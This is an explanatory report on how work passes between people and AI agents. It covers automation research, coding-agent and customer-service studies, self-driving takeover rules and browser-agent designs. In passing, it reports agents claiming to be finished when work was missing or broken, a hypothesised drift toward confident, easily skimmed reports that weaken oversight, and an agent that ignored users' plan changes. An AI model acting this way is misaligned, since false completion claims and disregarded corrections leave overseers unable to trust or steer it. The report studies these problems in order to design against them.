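Deciding what to trust is harder still, because the agent's own account may be wrong. In a survey of developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 41% said that agents often claimed to be finished when parts were missing or broken. Fifty-nine percent found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written, although 83% said that agents reduced their workload overall. Rechecking every step would take the analyst nearly as long as starting over. She should probably check the deleted rows first, since the charts wouldn't reveal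 a mistake there.

### Experiments on people out of the loop

Long before language models, psychologists studied what happens when a machine makes the decisions and then stops working. They use the term "situation awareness" for a person's current sense of what is going on in the work, what it means and what comes next.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend or make decisions. When the system failed, people had to decide by themselves, and low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. How much awareness they lost depended on how much control they had kept while the system worked. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was the change from actively making decisions to passively following them.

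Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, divided a task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. They defined ten levels of automation by assigning each part to the person, the computer or both. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen. In some ten-minute trials, the automation failed three times and the students had to work by hand for a minute. While the automation worked, the students did best when they made the plans and the computer carried them out. But Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports that leaving the execution to the computer made it harder to recover from a failure.

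Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, name this trade-off after the idea that taller trees fall harder. The main evidence is their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by how much the automation did and used Kendall's tau to compare that ranking with the ranking of the results. Tau is 1 if the two rankings agree completely and −1 if one reverses the other.

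| Result | Experiments | Average tau with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

These figures are rankings, which show the direction of an effect but not its size, so a manager can't use them to estimate how much worse a person will do. The workload result also narrowly missed statistical significance.

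The trade-off looked much stronger when the automation chose the action as well as analysing information. In experiments that crossed this boundary, tau for performance after a breakdown was −0.90. That would be a concern for agents, which both choose actions and carry them out, but only two of the six experiments in that comparison measured performance after a breakdown.

Most participants in the meta-analysis were students. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested expert operators in a realistic nuclear plant simulator and did not find the trade-off reported in the meta-analysis. Wickens and colleagues reply that the failure was in the plant rather than the automation. A valve did not close, but the software that helped the operators run their procedures kept working. The study also had no measure of routine performance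 and only eight crews in each condition, and the operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation.

The first objection seems decisive for handoffs, because the person taking over has to manage without the AI agent. But it doesn't show that experts suffer as much as students do, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for real workplaces.

### Coming back to interrupted work

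A supervisor who returns to an agent's task after an hour is in a similar position to someone returning from an interruption. Researchers measure the resumption lag, the time between returning to a task and taking the first action on it.

Altmann and Trafton's "memory for goals" account explains the lag in resuming a task through activation, roughly how easily a goal comes to mind. A suspended goal's activation fades while newer goals, such as answering an email, compete with it. People resume faster if they rehearse their next step in the few seconds before they switch, or if they return to a cue they associate with the goal. Even a small cue can help. *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks* (Parnin and Rugaber, 2009) cites an experiment in which people took longer to resume when the mouse pointer had moved from the last button they clicked to a corner of the screen.

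Programmers take much longer to resume work after a break than the seconds measured in laboratory studies. Parnin and Rugaber analysed about 10,000 recorded sessions by 85 programmers, counting a new session after any break of at least 15 minutes. In sessions that included editing, the programmers made their first edit within a minute only 10% of the time, and took more than half an hour about 30% of the time. In 1,213 sessions recorded in more detail from 12 of the programmers, they made their first edit without looking at other parts of the code only 7.5% of the time. They typically visited several places first, seven on average.

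Not all of this time was spent remembering. Parnin and Rugaber think the longest delays reflect debugging, and their recordings don't cover work outside the programming tool. But these people were mostly returning to programs they already knew, whereas the analyst never knew the agent's plan, so no cue can remind her of it. An open file helps someone who remembers why they opened it, but the analyst needs the reason in writing.

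An agent's request for help also interrupts the person's own work. Parnin's essay *Programmer Interrupted* cites research in which programmers often needed at least seven minutes to go from high to low memory load. They particularly disliked interruptions while editing several places at once or tracing how data moves through a program. Unless the matter is urgent, an agent that needs someone to take over should therefore let them reach a good stopping point first, and keep its own state in order until then.

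### Finishing what a coding agent started

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing this handoff directly. In the study, 54 computer science students had 50 minutes to build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. The researchers randomly gave each student either an agent that edited their files or a chatbot that supplied only short, generic pieces of code. Students with the chatbot had to write or adapt the program themselves.

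The students then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only short extracts of it. For example, they had to say which functions it contained and what would happen if a line changed. Finally, they had 20 minutes to add another way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button. Everyone had only the chatbot for this part, so the agent group had to take over code that their agent had written.

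The agent group finished the first task faster and more accurately, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions. When they had to extend the program, they did only slightly better than the chatbot group, although they started from better code.

After a statistical adjustment for the accuracy of the starting code, the agent group did worse. This comparison is slightly unreliable because students who wrote equally accurate code without an agent were probably better programmers, and adjusting for scores on a short background quiz can only partly correct for this. A person who takes over from an agent gets both the better code and the weaker understanding, so the unadjusted result is more relevant to someone deciding whether to use an agent. It suggests that the two effects roughly cancelled out.

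Agent users who knew more programming produced first versions of similar quality to those who knew less, but understood them much better. A manager therefore can't tell from a working program whether the person credited with writing it could repair it. Students who pasted the task description into the prompt or accepted edits automatically also understood their programs less well, though this may partly reflect which students chose to work that way.

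The agent ran on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, and the program was small enough to read in full. A current agent would probably have finished both parts alone. People would then need to take over less often, but the remaining cases would tend to be difficult.

There is less evidence on how long repairs take. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Becker and colleagues with the coding tool Cursor. Developers using it took 19% longer on their tasks but believed it had saved them 20%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the tool's suggestions and spent 9% of their time cleaning up its code. The slowdown is weak evidence about today's much stronger agents, but the developers' misjudgment of the time saved is a reason to measure repair time instead of asking people to estimate it.

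*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) examined the errors developers missed in a task with six logic errors. Two developers working with an agent left seven errors between them, two working without one left five, and nobody found all six. The study is far too small to be conclusive.

### From a chatbot to a person

When an AI customer-service agent hands a chat over to a human worker, the worker can usually read the whole conversation and so misses little information. The customer may already be angry by then, though.

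*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on Taobao, the shopping platform of the Chinese company Alibaba. It ran in August 2024 with 647 workers and 680,676 chats. The experiment randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise an AI agent that answered standard requests, while they handled everything else themselves. The other 345 handled all their chats without the agent.

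Monitoring software passed a chat from the agent to a worker if the agent couldn't solve the problem (a technical escalation) or if the customer expressed frustration (an emotional escalation). Workers could also take over on their own judgement. In all three cases, the worker then finished the chat.

The agent made chats shorter and hardly changed how often customers came back with the same problem, but it substantially lowered ratings for the chats it was allowed to handle. Human takeovers preserved quality after technical escalations, but less so after emotional ones, when workers sent fewer messages, asked for less information and offered fewer solutions. When workers stepped in on their own judgement, before the customer was thoroughly frustrated, their effort and the ratings both fell less.

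Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that early intervention is essential. Their experiment doesn't quite prove this, because it randomized which workers had the agent but not when or why they took over a chat. Workers may have stepped in early when they thought they were likely to succeed, and a furious customer may give a low rating however the chat is handled. Pay might also have affected how hard workers tried. They received a quality bonus for the chats that only people could handle, but their pay for the others seems to have depended only on volume. This would have given them little financial reason to win back an angry customer, though it can't explain why they worked harder after technical escalations, which paid the same.

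The supervising workers also had less routine work, so they switched away less often from the chats that the agent could not handle. This benefit would not show up in an analysis of the handed-over chats alone. Across all chats, service was faster and its quality did not change materially. However, the agent was eligible for fewer than 10% of all chats, and customers rated only 17%.

Independent evidence of this quality is rare. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports an operator's own test of a new version of its assistant. The share of replies offering to connect the customer to a person fell from 9.56% to 2.49%, while transfers stayed at about 8%. Neither figure measures whether the people who took over solved the customers' problems.

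### Whether supervising agents wears skills away

A person can rebuild the state of a task only if they still know how to do that kind of work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that current agents undermine this knowledge, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer".

One argument for supervising an agent while it works is that people can't reliably catch its mistakes by reading its output afterwards. The supervisor has to stay attentive, keep track of what the agent is doing and know the subject. But agents produce more text than a supervisor can read and ask for approval so often that people stop looking closely and start taking shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. People also lose practice as they do less of the work themselves, which leaves them poorly prepared for the rare cases when the agent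 most needs their help. Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve reports that sound confident and are easy to skim, training will favour agents that write such reports, making supervision harder still.

The argument covers three kinds of loss, and the evidence for them differs:

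- People lose track of the current task. The experiments on automation support this well, and Balepur and colleagues found something similar with code. But a person can recover from it, often within minutes or hours.
- People never acquire the skill. Balepur and colleagues cite two studies in which coding tools hindered learning. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes an operator without formal training in software engineering who used an agent to build a working healthcare platform that she could not have built alone. If the agent gets stuck on the code, the shop's remedy of passing the task to the person in charge won't work for her, and she will need a programmer.
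- People lose a skill they once had. To show this, researchers would have to test the same people before and after months of working with agents, ideally alongside others who worked without them.

The third kind has the weakest support. Mitchell and colleagues present no new data, though they cite reports of declining skills and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Reduced connectivity while a tool does part of the work doesn't necessarily mean that people have lost the ability to do it themselves. The classic experiments can't show skill loss either, because a ten-minute trial is too short for anyone to forget a skill.

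People would probably still lose a skill they had stopped using for years. But much of that loss would come from no longer doing the work, and supervision itself may do little harm. Someone who solves difficult cases every morning and supervises an agent every afternoon is still practising. The Taobao workers did both kinds of work, and Wang, Zhu and colleagues warn that a purely supervisory role could erode skills over time.

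The feedback loop is also a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential". People tend to prefer models that agree with them, which is one part of the loop, but nobody has shown that supervisors' fatigue has changed how a deployed agent behaves.

Critics might argue that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. This difference makes adapting harder, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Better interfaces might help, though Mitchell and colleagues doubt that they can fix fatigue or a lack of expertise unless organisations also change how they arrange the work.

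### Keeping a person oriented at low cost

Some of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose make people do part of the thinking. A reviewer might write down a decision before seeing the agent's, or regularly do the underlying task without AI. Other remedies test the reviewer, for instance by planting known errors in the agent's output to see who notices them. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) uses planted faults in an experiment to compare how well programmers understand code they wrote, code a model wrote for them and code they have never seen. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that planting errors in a workplace amounts to surveillance. Somebody also has to make sure that none of the errors reaches a customer. People also tend to dislike systems that stop them from relying on AI too much.

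An easier approach is to show returning workers what happened while they were away. In *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks* (2010), Parnin and DeLine surveyed 371 programmers, who relied heavily on notes to resume their work. They then tested two automatic displays of a programmer's recent activity, one a summary and the other chronological. Programmers with either display were twice as likely to complete their interrupted tasks as those who had only notes. An agent's software already logs everything such a display needs. However, the programmers were looking at their own recent work, and the same display might help much less with an agent's.

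Jin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Calm Agent*, design for people who give an agent a few seconds of attention at a time. The user can delegate a goal in words, adjust something with a button or check the current state. All three actions work on one stored description of the task:

*T* = ⟨*G*, *C*, *S*, *A*, *H*⟩

Here *G* is the goal, *C* the constraints, *S* the observable state, *A* the actions now available and *H* the history. The description is separate from the conversation, so a returning user doesn't have to read old messages to learn the task's status. In the prototype, Orvlet, each task appears as a small label at the edge of the screen, which fades after three seconds of inactivity. If the agent needs an answer, the question stays there until the user reads or dismisses it.

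Jin and colleagues demonstrate Orvlet by playing music, showing clocks and a countdown, looking up how many people have starred a software project and comparing share prices. They offer a framework, a prototype and a list of open problems, but no test of whether people return to work faster or make fewer mistakes with it. The demonstrations are also much easier to take over than the returns report. A countdown, for example, needs no explanation. Of the four things the analyst has to rebuild, the stored description has fields only for the goal and the state. It includes the reasons and what somebody has verified only if they happen to be in the history.

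*Omo* proposes the kind of study that is missing, a test of whether people resume an agent's work correctly. It would compare the paper's interface, which gives each project its own virtual room, with two alternatives: well-named sessions and a fixed two-dimensional layout. For the returns report, that would mean counting how many analysts notice the deleted returns before the manager drops the wrong supplier.

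## What should happen when nobody takes over

Sometimes nobody answers a takeover request because the driver has fallen asleep or the manager is on a plane. The system then needs a fallback, and the most precise published rules for fallbacks are those for cars.

### From the request to a standstill

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways at up to 130 km/h while the driver does something else. It calls the takeover request a "transition demand". For a problem known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the car must issue the demand early enough that it can still stop by itself before getting there. For an unexpected problem, such as roadworks, or a system failure, the car must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem.

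The regulation then sets out this sequence:

| Seconds after the demand | What the car has to do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Give a visual warning together with a sound or vibration, stop any film or game on its own screens, and keep driving |
| 4 at the latest | Escalate the warning, with a vibration or similar signal that the driver can feel |
| 10 at the earliest | Start a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which means switching on the hazard lights and braking to a stop, normally at no more than 4 m/s² |
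| At standstill | Switch the system off, leave the hazard lights on and stay there until somebody drives the car manually |

At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres in the first ten seconds. Braking at 4 m/s² takes another nine seconds and 163 metres, so the car travels more than half a kilometre before it stops. At 60 km/h, it stops after about 14 seconds and 200 metres. The car may slow down during the ten seconds, which would shorten both distances.

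In the simulator experiments, a driver who used up the whole time budget had reached the obstacle. Under the regulation, the car starts to brake when the ten seconds are over, and it must also be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane. This protects the slowest drivers. With the invented takeover times from the earlier example, about one in 1,000 drivers would still not have responded after ten seconds.

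The car should stop wherever the risk is lowest in the circumstances. A system that drives faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during this manoeuvre, for instance to reach the hard shoulder, but a slower one may stop in its own lane. After a severe failure, the car may start the manoeuvre at once. If a collision is imminent, it must brake as hard as necessary or swerve, whether or not the driver has responded.

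The car also has to check that the driver is available before a handover is needed. It issues a transition demand if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. If it hasn't detected at least two signs of availability in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, it gives a warning, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. A driver who falls asleep at 130 km/h could therefore sleep for about 64 seconds before the car stops: 30 until the car detects it, 15 of warning, 10 of transition demand and 9 of braking.

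Before completing the takeover, the system has to confirm that the driver is attentive, for example from the direction of their gaze, as well as holding the wheel. The driver can override this by steering, braking or accelerating. The attention check should prevent some of the fast but blind takeovers seen in experiments.

### New rules and fewer cars

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the supplier AUTOCRYPT, the rules distinguish systems that need a "fallback user" from systems that have none. A system that needs a fallback user has to verify that this person is ready before it transfers control. If nobody responds, the car has to bring itself to a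 "mitigated risk condition", a safe and controlled state.

According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the new rules rely more on monitoring and a safety case (the manufacturer's documented argument that its system is safe) than on pass/fail tests. This probably gives manufacturers more freedom over timing than Regulation 157 does.

The version for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives those countries six months to object. The draft counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object, so it can take effect no earlier than the end of January 2027. Regulation 157 was also on the Council of the EU's list of regulations up for amendment in June, so the 2023 timings may change.

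Carmakers have been giving up on Level 3. BMW left its Personal Pilot L3 out of the 7 Series facelift planned for late April 2026, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). Mercedes-Benz had already removed Drive Pilot from the new S-Class. The BMW system cost €6,000 and worked only on motorways at up to 60 km/h, while the Mercedes system worked at up to 95 km/h. BMW cited limited customer benefit and a lack of demand, as heise online's *Autonomous Driving* reports. TechInsights' analyst note *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) adds that the underlying handover problem was "managed rather than solved".

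Both companies now focus on what they call Level 2+. S&P Global Mobility (2026) describes a BMW assistant that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways at up to 130 km/h, though they still have to watch the road.

### Who answers for the car

In Britain, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines the "transition period" as the time between a demand to take control and the deadline for doing so. The person in the car who must take control is the "user-in-charge", who is in a position to control the vehicle but is not controlling it while an authorised self-driving feature is on. The section defining this role was not yet in force when the Act passed.

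Part 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, *Criminal liability for vehicle use*, gives the user-in-charge immunity from offences arising from how the vehicle drives. According to SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, each vehicle also has an "authorised self-driving entity", which is responsible for how it drives.

Suppose the transition period lasts ten seconds:

- In the sixth second, the car breaks the speed limit. The user is immune, because the period is still running.
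- In the eighth second, she takes over. A second later she hits a van that the car had been following too closely. She remains immune if the collision resulted from what the car did, unless it also resulted from her driving less well than a careful and competent driver would have done in the circumstances.
- In the twelfth second, she is still asleep, and the car commits an offence while it is slowing down. Her immunity has ended, although she has never touched the wheel.

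*Moral Crumple Zones* (Madeleine Clare Elish, 2019) describes how rules about responsibility for automated systems can go wrong. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", a person takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails, which protects the system and its makers.

The Act handles this well in the second case, since a driver who has had control for one second isn't responsible for the car's earlier mistakes. The third case is harder. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act*, a law firm's guide, gives the end of a transition demand as a prime example of when the user becomes liable. Someone who never noticed the demand loses immunity at the same moment as someone who ignored it, and in the curve experiment by Favaro and colleagues, half the drivers never noticed the visual warning. The Act offers some protection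 here too, because the user loses immunity only if the car issued the demand as its authorisation requirements specify.

Elish's objection has more force at Level 2. The Act's immunity covers only authorised self-driving features, so a driver supervising a hands-free system at 130 km/h has no immunity, however little they were driving. Carmakers are moving their customers toward that position.

### Remote help for driverless taxis

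A driverless taxi has nobody in the driver's seat to alert, so operators employ people to help remotely. A report by the office of US Senator Markey says these people give approvals or clarifications when a car meets a confusing situation. The car therefore hands over one decision but keeps the task.

Waymo, which runs the best-known of these services, told the senator that its remote staff "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle" (The Star, *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, 2026). Only a US team that handles crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped car. Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don't Drive* reports that such a move happens at 2 mph and that the car can reject the advice it gets.

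Waymo had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, according to its paper *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026). They work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. The median one-way signal delay is about 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 for those abroad. A question and its answer therefore spend 0.3 to 0.5 seconds in transit, during which a car at 50 km/h travels four to seven metres.

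These are network delays and don't include the time a person needs to open the request, understand the scene and decide. Drivers who are already sitting in the car need almost three seconds on average, so remote staff can't rescue a car from an emergency, and the car has to be safe while it waits. According to Particle News, Waymo also reports that its cars resolve most of their requests before a person responds.

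Waiting times can also rise suddenly when many cars need help at once. Suppose each request takes 30 seconds of a person's time and a power cut leaves 500 cars in front of dark traffic lights. Seventy people could answer 140 requests a minute, so the last cars would wait three and a half minutes before anyone looked at their requests, and some of them would be blocking a junction by then.

Senator Markey's office questioned seven companies and found that delays in remote assistance varied and that each company decided for itself how much delay was unsafe. All seven claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The office doubts this because of a National Transportation Safety Board investigation into an incident with a Waymo car. A reposted news article, techyes' *Robotaxi remote assistance markey investigation waymo tesla* (2026), lists incidents related to remote staff, including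 one in Austin, Texas, in which a Waymo car drove past a school bus. Wrong advice can be more dangerous than none, since a car that receives no advice can stay where it is.

### When stopping does the damage

Software agents often have no safe point at which to stop partway through a task. Suppose a shop's supplier has raised its prices, and an agent has to update 4,000 products on a Friday evening. It closes the checkout so that nobody can order while the prices are half changed. By seven o'clock it has updated 3,700 products and finds that the other 300 would more than double in price. Only a manager may approve that, and the manager will be back on Monday at nine.

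If the agent simply stops, the shop takes no orders for 62 hours. With invented losses for each hour, the choices look like this:

| Fallback | State of the shop until Monday | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Checkout closed, at $150 an hour | $9,300 |
| Undo | Open with all the old prices, at $20 an hour | $1,240 |
| Finish only what is reversible | Open with 3,700 new prices and 300 products hidden, at $10 an hour | $620 |
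| Pass the request on | Checkout closed until a deputy manager answers after half an hour | $75 |

Passing the request to the deputy looks cheapest, but only if the deputy answers. The agent does better to combine the last two options by hiding the 300 products, reopening the checkout and then contacting the deputy. Half an hour of waiting then costs $5 instead of $75. If the deputy doesn't answer either, the shop can stay that way until Monday.

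The best holding state depends on the task. Undoing the changes is safer when the new prices themselves may be wrong, because the shop can change a price back but has to honour or cancel any orders customers placed in the meantime. The agent also needs permission in advance to hide products, since nobody will be there to grant it.

The rule for planned events in Regulation 157 would have prevented most of this trouble. The agent could have compared all 4,000 prices before it closed the checkout, when the manager was still in the building. If a question can come up only during the work, the latest time to ask it is

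deadline − time allowed for an answer − time needed to reach a safe state

If the checkout has to reopen by eight, the agent has to ask the deputy by 7:20, which leaves half an hour for an answer and ten minutes to restore the old prices. Like the car, the agent should also check that somebody is available before it starts a step that may need them.

### Silence, refusal and late answers

An approval request that times out should count as denied, as it does in Caldeira's demonstration server. If unanswered requests counted as approved, a blocker would only delay the forbidden action, and the busiest managers would approve the most requests because they leave the most unanswered.

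A refusal can mean that someone is unavailable or that they have decided against the request. If a colleague turns down a case because they are busy, the agent can ask the next person. A manager who rejects new prices, however, has made the decision, and sending the same request to one deputy after another until somebody agrees would make the approval worthless.

There is little evidence on how long the timeout should be. Caldeira's five minutes is a setting in a demonstration, and good measurements of how long people take to answer agents' approval requests are hard to find. A company can measure this from the times its software already logs, counting until the answer arrives, not just until the request is delivered. It shouldn't use the average, for the same reason that an average takeover time makes a poor time budget. One reasonable arrangement is to send a reminder, by phone if the first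 request was an email, after the time in which half of past requests were answered. The agent can turn to the next person after the time in which 90% were answered. If a task can't wait that long, it needs a holding state that the agent can reach without help.

Somebody may still respond after the fallback has begun. Under Regulation 157, a driver can take over during the minimum risk manoeuvre, but once the car has stopped, the system stays off until somebody restarts the engine. An agent should be similarly cautious about resuming an old plan if the manager approves the higher prices on Monday, since its saved state may be out of date.

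## Handing work from a person to a model

A person can hand unfinished work to an agent by starting a task and asking the agent to complete it, or by interrupting a running agent, doing some steps themselves and letting it carry on. For example, the manager who comes back on Monday and settles the 300 doubtful prices still wants the agent to finish the update.

### What the model cannot see

Suppose the shop's agent is ordering 20 lamps on a supplier's website. An employee takes over the browser, phones the supplier, changes the quantity to 24 and hands back. The agent now finds 24 lamps in the cart, but three things are missing:

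- The reason for the edit. The supplier packs lamps by the dozen and charges extra for opening a box.
- The work off screen. The employee learned about the boxes on the phone, so no web page mentions them.
- The intention. He wants the lamps before Saturday's sale, so a cheaper, slower delivery would be useless.

The agent's instructions still read "order 20 lamps", so it may treat the 24 as a mistake and change it back. A one-sentence note from the employee would prevent this, but people may not think to leave one after taking over a browser for two minutes.

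When the person starts the task, the agent has no earlier steps of its own to go on. According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, agent mode in the Atlas browser works in the user's current browsing session and can continue a task already begun in a tab. It gets a half-completed form as it stands, but can't tell from the form whether the user left a field blank on purpose or hadn't reached it yet.

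Some tools let the user attach an explanation to the part of the work it concerns. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a browser where the user can select part of a page and leave a comment on it for ChatGPT. A comment on the quantity field, such as "24 because of the box size", would tell the agent why the quantity is 24.

### Why people step in

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues recorded how 20 people shared web tasks with an agent, a Chrome extension that ran on GPT-4o. Each person did ten assigned tasks, such as finding a return flight from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and ten of their own choice, which gave 400 trajectories. The agent highlighted each action before taking it, and the person could let it proceed, pause it or take over.

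On the set tasks, the agent averaged 7.1 steps and the person 1.6. On the other tasks, they averaged 6.1 and 0.9. These averages imply about 500 human steps in total, but the paper reports 1,476. Participants could try a task up to three times and chose which attempt to submit, so the records may leave out some of the worst handoffs.

People stepped in for three kinds of reason:

- The agent had made a mistake or was stuck, for instance repeating an action that did nothing.
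- The agent was going against their wishes. Sometimes it ignored a stated limit, such as shoes under $100. Sometimes the person hadn't stated the wish, and thought of a brand of toothpaste only on seeing the agent choose another.
- The page was too difficult for the agent, as with some menus and captchas, or the person wanted to prevent a mistake that nobody could undo.

The information an agent needs when it resumes depends on why the person took over. If the person only solved a captcha, the agent can continue from the current page. If the person swapped one toothpaste for another, the agent also needs to find out whether that preference applies to the rest of the shopping list.

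### Four styles of stepping in

Guo and colleagues measured how often each person intervened, how many steps they took, how late in the task they took them and how often they returned control. A clustering program then sorted the participants into four groups:

| Style | How often the person steps in | When | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely | No clear pattern | The agent finishes most tasks alone |
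| Takeover | Rarely | Late | The person usually keeps control and finishes |
| Hands-on | Often, and for many steps | Fairly late | The person returns control some of the time |
| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | The person consistently returns control |

The researchers told the program to form four groups, so these 20 people are weak evidence that users come in exactly four kinds. They were also all between 20 and 30 and familiar with AI agents. But designers can still use the difference in how often people return control. An agent working with a collaborative user has to resume the task repeatedly, while one working with a takeover user rarely gets control back.

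### Predicting when someone will step in

Guo and colleagues also trained models to predict, before each of the agent's actions, whether the user would intervene. The models received the history, the current page and the proposed action. The hands-off group had no interventions to predict, so the researchers left it out. In the remaining test data, people intervened at 14.7% of steps.

| Predictor | Steps predicted correctly | Interventions caught | Alarms that were right |
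|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts "no intervention" | 85.3% | 0% | No alarms |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 68.1% | 32.4% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with two examples and reasoning | 64.1% | 56.8% | 22.1% |
| Gemma 27B before training | 23.9% | 91.9% | 15.4% |
| Gemma 27B after training | 85.3% | 21.6% | 50.0% |

The paper reports a 61.4 to 63.4% improvement in accuracy. These figures are percentage points, measured against untrained models that were much less accurate than always predicting no intervention. The trained Gemma model only matches the accuracy of that simple rule. It predicted an intervention at about 16 of 251 steps, and half of those predictions were right, which is a real improvement over the other models, but it caught only 8 of roughly 37 interventions.

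In a second study, an agent used a trained predictor to ask for help only when an intervention seemed likely. Sixteen people rated it 36.8% higher on average than earlier participants had rated the original agent. Only four of the sixteen had used both versions. The new agent also interrupted people less, and they may have rated it higher just for that reason. Comparing it with a version that asked equally often but at random moments would have shown how much the prediction contributed.

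Even a model that perfectly predicted when people step in would repeat their mistakes about when to do so. If someone fails to notice a wrong delivery address, for example, the model learns that wrong addresses need no attention.

### Passing a browser back and forth

Magentic-UI, an experimental interface by Mozannar and colleagues, shows the agent's browser beside the conversation. The user can pause the agent at any time and click in that browser, which gives them control immediately. They then see a notice that they are in control and should tell the agent about any changes. They resume the agent by sending a message.

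A lead model keeps the plan that the user approved at the start. In every round, it judges whether the current step is complete, whether the plan needs changing and who should act next. The lead model can also assign steps to the user, who counts as a member of the team, such as solving a captcha. If the user has logged in to a website, the lead model can see this on the page, mark the step complete and move on, but it can learn about a phone call only if the user reports it.

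The evaluation provides little evidence about whether this works. The large gain in tasks solved came from simulated users who had no tools, so they could advise the agent but not use the browser. Evidence on handing over control comes from 12 people who tried the system in one-hour sessions, each running three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and comparing aquarium ticket prices.

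These participants took over when the agent was slow or wrong, for instance when it looked up Monday prices instead of weekend ones. Some took over out of curiosity or to enter personal details themselves. Some captchas rejected the human as well as the agent. After handing the task back, several participants found that the agent ignored their changes to the plan, and one complained that it had "a set idea of what it wanted to do". Four participants wanted to correct a step the agent had already completed and have it run again from there, but the interface didn't allow this.

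The study is a good source of problems to design for, but it didn't measure how often the agent continued correctly after a takeover. The evaluation dates from spring 2025, when Magentic-UI ran on GPT-4o or o4-mini.

### What agents record while a person has control

The employee who takes over to pay for the lamps doesn't want the agent to see his card number. But if the software records nothing during his turn, the agent won't see his other changes either.

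OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* describes a product the company has since withdrawn. To protect privacy, the agent took no screenshots while the user controlled the browser. When the user handed back control, the agent tried to continue from its earlier state, but sometimes it had to set up the run again or ask the user a second time.

The current product protects less of the work. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a separate sign-in form that sends the username and password to the browser without showing them to the model. The user can also take over the whole browser, but the page doesn't specify what the software records during that time. The takeover may also fail. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* describes how the reviewer was asked to take over a browser whose controls had frozen.

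Two pages of Google's documentation also don't say whether Gemini receives screenshots of what the user does while in control. *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* lists one button for taking over a task and another for giving it back, and says that Google's password manager doesn't share passwords with Gemini. *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* advises users to take control and type payment details into the web page, never into the chat.

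According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, Claude takes screenshots of the browser tabs it is working in, and everything visible in them becomes part of the conversation. Claude can't filter out sensitive content, and the page describes no separate mode for when the user takes over. A screenshot may therefore include a card number that the user types into one of these tabs. For passwords, the password manager 1Password can fill in a login without Claude receiving it.

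Companies that build their own agents face the same choice. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers them a live view of the browser, with controls for taking it over and releasing it, and replays of recorded sessions. These companies should check whether a replay includes their staff's turns at the browser, and who can watch it.

Hiding only the secrets seems the best compromise. A separate form or a password manager can keep the card number from the model while the software still records ordinary clicks. If the whole turn must stay private, the agent can still compare the page before and after. If the quantity changed from 20 to 24, it can ask "Should I keep the 24 lamps?" before it continues. This reveals only what is already on the page, and the employee's answer explains the change.

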